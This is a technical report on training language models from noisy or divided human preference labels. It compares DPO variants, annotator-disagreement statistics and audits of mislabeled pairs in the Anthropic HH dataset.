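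With one label per pair, all these cases produce the same data, a series of independent labels that each have an 80% chance of favoring A. A training method that receives only these labels will therefore produce the same model in every case. Choosing a loss means assuming that the minority labels are either opinions or errors. DPO fits a probability of 0.8, which is right if they are opinions and too weak if they are errors. The flip likelihood with ε = 0.2 fits a probability of 1, which is right only if they are errors.

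Collecting several labels per pair can show whether disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in some of them. If A has an 80% chance of winning each label on every pair, four annotators will all agree on 41% of pairs. If everyone prefers A on 60% of pairs and people are evenly split on the rest, A still wins 80% of labels overall, but all four annotators will agree on 65% of pairs.

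Asking the same person twice is more direct, because someone who makes random slips 20% of the time will contradict their own earlier label in 32% of cases, while someone with a settled opinion will repeat it. Recording who gave each label also helps. Across two similar pairs, the same person will choose the minority response both times in 20% of cases if a fifth of people hold a stable minority view, but in only 4% if the cause is random slips. However, RE-PO, which estimates each annotator's reliability from agreement with the model, would rate a person with consistent minority tastes as unreliable. Asking annotators for their reasons can resolve such cases by showing whether they found a response too long, which is a matter of taste, or overlooked a factual error.

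### A 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a detailed answer to a brief one, 40% prefer the brief one, and nobody makes a mistake. The table gives the average update to the margin in favor of the detailed answer. This update is 0.6 times the gradient weight of a majority label minus 0.4 times that of a minority label.

| Loss | g = 0 | g = 0.41 | g = 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
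| DPO | 0.10 | 0 | −0.35 | 0.60 |
| Sigmoid | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.009 | no finite optimum |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.002 | no finite optimum |

At a margin of 0.41, where DPO stops, the sigmoid loss and Hölder-DPO still push almost as hard as at the start. They keep pushing the model toward certainty that the detailed answer is better, which is a drawback of the same symmetry that cancels random flips.

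The effect on the model's answers also depends on β, because the margin changes the odds between two responses by a factor of e^(g/β). If the reference model gives the detailed and the brief answer equally often, the trained model will give the brief one this often:

| Margin | Share of brief answers, β = 1 | Share of brief answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (DPO's best fit) | 40% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.005% |
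| 3 | 5% | about 1 in 10 trillion |

With β = 1, DPO's best fit reproduces the annotators' split. With the common setting of β = 0.1, the model almost never gives the brief answer, even though the loss has fitted the preference correctly. If the model always gives its most likely response, it will give the detailed answer every time under any of these losses.

With a moderate margin, the user's wording can still change which answer the model favors. If that wording makes a brief answer 100 times more likely relative to a detailed one, it overcomes DPO's odds of 58 to 1 for the detailed answer, but not the odds of 22,000 to 1 at a margin of 1. ROPO's best fit to a 60–40 split is a preference probability of 0.88, which gives odds of several hundred million to one, despite the DPO term meant to keep preferences softer.

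### How often annotators disagree, and why

Estimating disagreement requires datasets with several labels per pair. The main one is MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes in detail. It has 10,461 response pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field, from a pool of 227 people. Annotators could choose a tie. The dataset also includes how strong their preferences were, which response they judged more helpful, truthful and harmless, and how long they took.

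Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analyzed MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs in which three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. They called a pair divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who found it significantly better. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

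The researchers then read samples of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and sorted them by likely cause. A pair could have more than one cause. The table lists the most common causes and some others.

| Cause | Share of divided pairs, MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
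| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response takes 356 words and the other 53, and neither length is wrong. The last row of the table includes mistakes that some annotators missed and others noticed but considered minor, so even that row isn't purely annotator error. Multiplying the shares suggests that mistakes in a response contributed to disagreement on only 5% to 6% of all pairs in each dataset. These figures are rough, because the samples were small and the researchers inferred the causes themselves.

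They also examined only divided pairs, so they could not find errors that all the annotators shared. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the random-flip model, in which annotators share one preference and disagree only by error. The causes of disagreement matter because the number of divided pairs alone would not have ruled that model out. Cho and colleagues classify 42% of MultiPref's pairs as unanimous, close to the 41% expected if each of four labels had a 20% chance of being flipped. The match is only approximate, since MultiPref allows ties.

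Public datasets often hide this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues note that the released version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also has three to five annotators per pair, but keeps only the three labels that agree most. If five annotators rate a pair −2, −2, 1, 1 and 2, where negative scores favor one response and positive scores the other, the released labels will be 1, 1 and 2, and a 60–40 split will look unanimous.

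### Reward models and judges on divided pairs

DPO's loss is calibrated, so with enough data a model should learn smaller margins for pairs on which annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this on reward models, which use the same logistic loss. They trained Llama-3-8B on each dataset, using either the majority label or every annotator's label, and evaluated the resulting models on 500 held-out pairs.

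Training on every label made the models less confident. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, the average probability given to the response the model favored fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But the models were about as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones. When the researchers tried to identify divided pairs by ranking all pairs from the smallest reward difference to the largest, a divided pair came before an agreed one only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A calibrated loss is therefore not enough by itself to detect disagreement. The models may have learned general preferences, such as for longer answers, without learning where people differ about them.

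Judge models have the same weakness, which affects most of the win rates in this report. With a standard judging prompt, a language model picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators were divided and 73% of those where they agreed. This kind of evaluation rewards a model for giving the judge's preferred answer every time, but not for keeping a minority's answer available.

Judges also favor one side on contested questions. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts they predicted would be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark drawn from real conversations. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always favored the response that complied. In six cases, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge ruled against that model in five.

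### Whether to take the majority as the truth

In Hölder-DPO, Fujisawa and colleagues treat the majority opinion in the training data as the true target and differing minority opinions as noise to filter out, which they describe as a utilitarian view. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic content or following instructions, where people mostly share an implicit standard. For forming opinions or deliberating, they call disregarding minority voices inappropriate and potentially harmful, and recommend methods that protect underrepresented groups. They also point to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once.

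The distinction is useful but hard to draw by topic. A fifth of MultiPref's divided pairs compared two refusals, and annotators disagreed about how to decline, even though safety is supposed to be a case of shared standards. Instruction following includes the unclear requests and differences over length that account for much of the disagreement in both datasets. A minority label is more likely to be an error on a question with a checkable answer than on a question of style, so the same dataset may need both treatments.

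Filtering by the model's confidence does not distinguish labeling errors from minority views. In the 60–40 example, a model that has become certain of the majority answer will assign a low probability to 40% of the labels, and an audit based on those probabilities would flag them all as errors.

### Soft labels

cDPO can keep disagreement in the training data if each pair has its own target probability p̂, such as the share of annotators who chose a response, instead of one smoothing value for the whole dataset. The gradient weight becomes p̂ − σ(g), so each pair settles at σ(g) = p̂, without the extra shrinking of ordinary cDPO.

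Few datasets come with vote shares, so *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) computes the target from the two responses' quality scores. The target is p̂ = σ(γm), where m is the gap between the scores and γ is a constant tuned on validation data. In the paper's illustration, a gap of 9 points on a 10-point scale gives a target of 0.95, and a gap of 3 gives 0.7.

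Kim and colleagues trained Gemma models on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's scores, and on Stanford Human Preferences, using Reddit votes. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations. With Reddit votes, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.23 using soft labels and 6.49 using DPO, down from 6.84 before preference training. With GPT-4's scores, the difference was smaller, at 7.53 for soft labels and 7.40 for DPO. They suggest that soft labels help more with human votes because human preferences are noisier. The soft labels reflect how close a comparison is, but a small gap in votes could mean either that most readers were indifferent or that they disagreed strongly.

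*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses p̂ differently. It replaces g in the DPO loss with (2p̂ − 1)g, which gives the gradient weight

(2p̂ − 1) · σ(−(2p̂ − 1)g).

An evenly split pair has no effect on training, and a unanimous one counts as it does under DPO. On the 60–40 pair, the weight starts at 0.10, the same as with soft-label cDPO, but it is still 0.07 at a margin of 3. The margin therefore keeps growing, and the model still moves toward certainty, though more slowly than on clearer pairs. Disagreement reduces how much a pair counts, but the model doesn't preserve the split.

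Geometric averaging scored higher than DPO and soft-label cDPO on planning tasks where the labeler was unsure. The soft labels were the probabilities that PaLM 2-L assigned to each verdict, and one dataset contained only planning tasks on which these probabilities were below 80%. Models trained on that dataset with geometric averaging beat PaLM 2-L's own answers 86.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% for DPO on the corresponding binary labels and 68.6% for soft-label cDPO. However, in a related test of how well models predicted preference labels, cDPO was the most accurate on average.

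The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between modeling preferences and generating text. They evaluated each model only on its most likely answer, so training had to rank the best response first, but the strength of the preference didn't matter. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the answers, so a model could not score higher by serving people who disagreed with PaLM 2-L.

### DPO-PRO: uncertainty about the preference rate

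A share of votes from a few annotators is itself uncertain. DPO-PRO, from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, starts with an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first response, and trains on the least favorable rate p within the range

(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q),

where ρ sets how wide the range is. The loss is linear in p, so the worst case is always at one end of the range. If the model favors the first response, the worst rate is q − √(ρq(1 − q)), and if it favors the second, it is q + √(ρq(1 − q)), kept between 0 and 1. This is the same as soft-label DPO with an added penalty of up to

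√(ρq(1 − q)) · |g|.

The penalty is usually largest for evenly split pairs and disappears for unanimous ones, so it limits the model's confidence where people disagree. In the 60–40 example, a ρ of 0.03 lowers the fitted probability from 0.6 to about 0.52. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case rate falls below one half whenever the model favors the majority's response, so the fitted margin is zero. At this ρ, DPO-PRO treats any split closer than about 65–35 as a tie.

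With only one binary label per pair, q is 0 or 1, the penalty is zero, and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. The researchers suggest instead averaging several annotators' votes, asking a judge model the same question repeatedly, or using a reward model's scores. Asking one judge repeatedly measures how inconsistent that judge is, not how much people disagree.

The DPO-PRO paper describes training a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback, with preference probabilities from a reward model, and mixing each probability with its reverse at a rate of 0, 0.3 or 0.6. The paper reports that DPO-PRO led at every noise level on the reward model's measures, but its table has Dr. DPO ahead at 0.3, with a win rate of 29.1% against at most 27.8% for DPO-PRO. At 0.6, DPO-PRO led DPO by about 2 points. At that rate a 90–10 preference becomes 42–58, so the training data favors the worse response, and a cautious method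 does better partly because it learns less from the data.

In another test, Llama-3-8B wrote reward functions for a program that allocates health workers' phone calls to mothers in India. A judge model compared each training pair ten times to get the vote share. Without added noise, DPO's win rate was 55.0% and DPO-PRO's was 35.3%. At a noise rate of 0.3, DPO's was 45.0% and DPO-PRO's was 63.9%. The penalty lowers the win rate when the estimated preferences are accurate.

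### PLC-DPO: reinforce, reverse or treat as a tie

PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, works with one label per pair. It sorts pairs by the model's own margin and uses no information about the annotators. The method computes z, the number of standard deviations by which a pair's margin is above or below the running average. It then scores three possibilities (the label is correct, the label is flipped, or the pair is a tie) and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. A high z raises the weight on "correct", a low z raises the weight on "flipped", and a z near zero raises the weight on "tie".

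These weights combine three losses: DPO's loss for the observed label, DPO's loss for the reversed label, and log(1 + e^|g|), which pulls the margin toward zero. Training begins with plain DPO, and the correction applied afterward is strongest on pairs where one weight is much larger than the other two.

Across 57 combinations of training data, base model and test set, PLC-DPO averaged a 60.5% win rate against DPO trained on the same data. The next best method, rDPO, averaged 55.5%. To test the tie mechanism, the researchers replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO rose from 58.3% without these ties to 68.5% with 30% ties, while RE-PO's rose from 46.8% to 51.6%.

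The evidence that PLC-DPO recognizes human disagreement is weaker. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for divided pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The averages are in the expected order and the differences are statistically significant, but even in the last group about 90% of the weight went to reinforcing or reversing the label.

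Most of the method's advantage comes from reversing labels. In an ablation with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average win rate over DPO on four test sets was 59.0% for the full method, 57.6% without the tie loss and 51.6% without the reversal. Reversal is the riskiest treatment for a minority opinion, because when a minority label conflicts strongly with the model's predictions, the method trains on the majority's preference instead.

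Pulling the margin to zero also works better when annotators are indifferent than when they disagree. Either response will do if annotators consider them equally good, but if half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other, a margin of zero leaves the choice to the reference model. A single number per pair cannot distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that can, by predicting both the average reward for each response and how much that reward varies between people. It learns from every annotator's label, including ties and the strength of each preference. On MultiPref, it picked the better response 66% of the time, the same as an ordinary reward model. It ranked a divided pair as more contentious than an agreed one 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model. This is a modest ability to identify divided pairs, but developers could use it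 to exclude them or handle them separately before training.

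## The Anthropic HH audit: finding mislabeled pairs in a public dataset

A model trained with a robust loss gives a low fitted probability σ(g) to labels that contradict what it learned from the rest of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues use this property to audit preference datasets. They train a model with Hölder-DPO, estimate the share of flipped labels from its fitted probabilities, and flag that share of the labels, starting with the least probable. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues (HH), they flagged about a quarter of the pairs.

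The audit starts with one epoch of supervised training on the preferred responses, followed by three epochs of Hölder-DPO with γ = 2. The researchers then compute σ(g) for every pair in the same dataset. This requires only the log-probabilities of the two responses, whereas audits based on influence functions require gradients and far more computation.

Sorting pairs by σ(g) gives the same ranking as sorting them by loss, as ROPO does, and either can be done with any trained model. Fujisawa and colleagues, however, present detecting flipped labels as something other versions of DPO cannot do.

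### Deriving the flip-rate estimate

If flipped pairs contribute almost nothing to the Hölder objective, training matches σ to the clean part of the data, which makes up only 1 − ε of the total. To absorb this factor, Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model's probabilities by a constant ξ. With A and B as defined for the Hölder divergence, the density power score becomes

γξ^(1+γ)B − (1+γ)ξ^γ A.

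Its derivative with respect to ξ is zero at ξ = A/B. If the model has learned the true probabilities and the flips add nothing to A, then A = (1 − ε)B, so ξ = 1 − ε.

As in the training loss, the researchers replace B with the average of σ^(1+γ) over the observed pairs. This causes a problem, because σ is at most 1 and σ^(1+γ) is therefore never larger than σ^γ. The ratio A/B is then at least 1, and the estimated flip rate is zero or negative for every dataset. They fix this by multiplying the ratio by the mean of σ, which gives

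ε̂ = 1 − (mean of σ^γ × mean of σ) / (mean of σ^(1+γ)).

The extra factor doesn't follow from the divergence. Fujisawa and colleagues chose it because it keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and gives the right answer in a simple case. (The paper's formula takes the minimum of zero and this quantity, which would always be zero, so they presumably meant the maximum.)

In the simple case, the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0. If 20% of the labels are flipped, all three means are 0.8, and the estimate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8/0.8 = 20%.

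### Ties and weak fits

The estimate equals the covariance of σ and σ^γ divided by the mean of σ^(1+γ), so it measures how much the fitted probabilities vary. Label errors are only one reason they vary.

Suppose a dataset has no errors, but half of its pairs are exact ties, with σ = 0.5, and the model is certain of the rest. With γ = 2, the mean of σ² is 0.625, the mean of σ is 0.75 and the mean of σ³ is 0.5625. The estimate is

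1 − (0.625 × 0.75)/0.5625 = 17%.

Weak fitting shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. The table shows the estimate at γ = 2 when the model favors the better response by the same margin in every pair.

| Margin for the better response | Estimate, 20% flips | Estimate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 21% |
| 3 | 19% | 38% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |

A model that has memorized every label, including the wrong ones, also gives an estimate of zero, because all its fitted probabilities are 1. Scoring each pair with a model trained on other pairs would reduce this risk.

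A mix of ties and errors can make the estimate misleading. If the model is certain and right on 45% of pairs, undecided on 45%, and certain that the label is wrong on the remaining 10%, the estimate is 25%. Flagging the lowest quarter would catch all the errors, but 60% of the flagged pairs would be ties. Sincere disagreement among annotators also raises the estimate. If annotators split 80–20 on every pair and the model becomes certain of the majority's choice, the estimate is 20% even though nobody made a mistake.

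### Tests with known flips

On the film-review task, the estimate leveled off above a flip rate of 20%, but it still ranked datasets correctly by noise level. The table shows how the results at a true rate of 40% depended on γ. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really were flipped. The last two columns can be calculated from the estimate and the precision.

| γ | Estimated flip rate | Precision | Share of flips found | Flip rate after removal |
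|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% | 24% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% | 18% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% | 10% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% | 10% |

The default of γ = 2 has the highest precision partly because it flags too few pairs. It misses almost half of the flips, and 24% of the labels are still wrong after the flagged pairs are removed. Removing the flagged pairs helps much more at γ = 6, even though more of them are correctly labeled.

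Some of the rise in the estimate comes from the formula itself, because for any fixed set of fitted probabilities, a larger γ gives a larger estimate, up to a limit of 1 minus the mean of σ. Without knowing the true rate, a reader can't tell from these numbers whether 24% or 44% is closer to it.

Fujisawa and colleagues describe both the estimates and the detection on Golden HH as nearly perfect with either base model, but flipped labels are unusually easy to spot in that dataset.

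### What the audit found in HH

Fujisawa and colleagues trained Phi-2 on the original HH data with no added flips. The estimated flip rate was about 25%, the highest of the three datasets they examined this way. The number of pairs flagged is set from this estimate, so flagging a quarter of them is not separate evidence that a quarter of the labels are wrong. The film-review test gave almost the same estimate, 24%, when the true rate was 40%, and the mixture of ties and errors above gives 25% when the true rate is 10%.

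The researchers inspected some of the removed pairs, without reporting how many, and found a pattern in which the user asks for something a model should refuse and both responses help. In one of the paper's two examples, the user wants to know how to snort cocaine, and the rejected response offers pictures or a video. In the other, the user asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings, and the rejected response suggests concealing a camera in a replica of a common item.

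Fujisawa and colleagues count both as flipped labels because the rejected response is more helpful. But annotators who cared about harm had good reason to prefer the less informative response, and reversing the labels would train the model to give better instructions for spying on people. Neither response in these pairs is worth learning from, so removing the pairs can fix the problem in a way that a loss that only corrects labels can't.

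The researchers then dropped the flagged pairs and retrained each method on the rest, and every method's win rate rose. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data both beat Hölder-DPO trained on the raw data, so in this test the robust loss was more useful as a filter than as the final training objective. Filtering this way requires a second training run. The researchers didn't compare it with removing a quarter of the pairs at random or by some other rule, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from finding wrong labels.

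### Relabeling HH by hand

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the same dataset with eight publicly available reward models trained on other data. All eight disagreed with the label on 7.1% of pairs, and between five and seven disagreed on another 18.7%. The combined share is about a quarter of the dataset, as in the other audit, though the two audits may not have flagged the same pairs. The combined share was 39% in the harmlessness part of HH and 21% in the helpfulness part.

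Three human annotators also relabeled 160 pairs, 40 from each of four groups ranging from no agreement with the label to full agreement. They could choose one response or mark both as good or both as bad, and they explained their choices.

The annotators mostly agreed with the reward models. Among the pairs that all eight models rejected and where most of the new annotators also disagreed with the old label, 64% were clear mistakes. In one, a user who likes board games as a date asks for other ideas, and the preferred response suggests board games again. But this group is only 7.1% of the dataset, so its clear mistakes amount to at most about 4.5% of HH. That figure is based on no more than 40 pairs and excludes mistakes in the other groups.

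Most of the remaining problems were not mislabeling. When the three annotators disagreed, only 2% of cases were clear mistakes. In 94%, they differed over personal taste, which qualities mattered, or how good a response had to be. When they called both responses bad, the main reasons were harmful advice (39%) and false or irrelevant content (36%). Pairs with two bad responses were common in the harmlessness part of HH, which fits the two examples from the Hölder-DPO audit.

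Yeh and colleagues flipped the labels that all eight models rejected, removed harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the label, and kept the rest, including pairs that came down to taste. They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the result. GPT-4o rated its responses at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts. Ties count as successes, so two equally good models would score above 50%.

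Accuracy at predicting preferences also rose, from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own version of the test set. The cleaned version should be easier to predict, because labels that conflicted with the reward models' scores had already been removed or reversed.

### What agreement rates can and can't show

A simpler way to estimate label error is to measure how often two people agree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labelers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found 62.7% agreement between human annotators on 500 comparisons that allowed ties, and 60.5% between people and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

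Turning agreement into an error rate takes an assumption about who is wrong. If two people each err independently at a rate ε and there are no differences of taste, they agree in a share

(1 − ε)² + ε²

of cases. An agreement of 63% then means that each person errs about 25% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. And if nobody erred but opinion on every pair split 75–25, agreement would be 62.5%. The 63% is compatible with error rates from zero to 37%.

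Newer judge models agree with each other more often. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro decide whether responses to medical questions met 454 specific criteria. Pairs of models agreed on 84% to 91% of the criteria, and all three agreed on 81.5%. Judging whether a response meets a specific criterion is easier than judging which of two responses is better. The paper also cautions that even a majority vote is not ground truth.

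Agreement between models doesn't guarantee agreement with people. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested older models as judges of safety comparisons and found that they matched human raters only 62% to 71% of the time. On self-harm, every model matched them less than 60% of the time. A committee of models is therefore least reliable for checking safety comparisons, which make up much of the harmlessness data.

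### Other ways to clean preference data

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets: HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table gives some of the methods' average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

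| Method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip those pairs instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs rejected by models trained on the same data | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Remove pairs by perplexity gap | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
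| Keep only the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that most of six outside reward models rejected gave the highest score on all four datasets. The method in the fourth row is most similar to the Hölder-DPO audit because it also uses models trained on the data being checked, though with an ordinary reward-model loss. Its gains were small, and on UltraFeedback it did worse than no cleaning.

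The last row gives a comparison that the HH audit lacks. Its filter ignores the responses and their labels and keeps 6,000 prompts chosen for complexity, yet it raised the score on HH from 6.00 to 6.72. Better results after filtering therefore don't prove that the removed labels were wrong.

Cleaning helped more on HH than on UltraFeedback. Of the eight methods that drop data, six raised the score on HH and only two on UltraFeedback. Yeh and Li also varied the share of pairs removed and conclude that 20% to 30% works best, in line with the known noise in HH. But their scores don't show a clear peak. On HH, removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% with the same-data reward models gave scores of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, and on UltraFeedback every share they tried scored lower than removing nothing.

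Flipping suspicious labels was worse than removing the pairs in 16 of the 20 comparisons. This matters for PerpCorrect (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which corrects labels as well as detecting errors. Qu and colleagues describe its signal as the difference in perplexity between the two responses. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in a text. Unlike the Hölder-DPO audit, PerpCorrect needs a small set of pairs with verified labels.

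Perplexity and the margin can rank the same pair differently. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.5 in the winner's favor, the trained model's log-probabilities were −38 for the winner and −45 for the loser. If the winner has 20 tokens and the loser 30, their perplexities are 6.7 and 4.5, so perplexity favors the loser. Perplexity divides the log-probability by length and doesn't use the reference model, so an audit based on it will flag different pairs than one based on the margin.

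Yeh and Li did not include PerpCorrect in the comparison, but the table has a related perplexity filter, which compares how much the prompt reduces the perplexity of each response. Removing the pairs it flagged helped on two datasets and hurt on two, while flipping them lowered the score on all four.

Yeh and Li also read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that most of the reward models had rejected and 50 that the filter had kept. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data, but some were labeled correctly. In HH, they read 100 pairs where the reward models and a GPT-4o judge disagreed about whether the label was reliable, and found that the two responses were usually of similar quality.

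These checks and the 160 relabeled pairs are the main evidence from manual review about what automatic audits flag, but none of them measures the precision of the Hölder-DPO audit on HH. Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark can't count false alarms or missed errors either, because it lacks verified labels. Relabeling 400 randomly chosen flagged pairs by hand, with the option to call both responses bad, would estimate the share of flagged pairs that are real mistakes to within about 5 percentage points.
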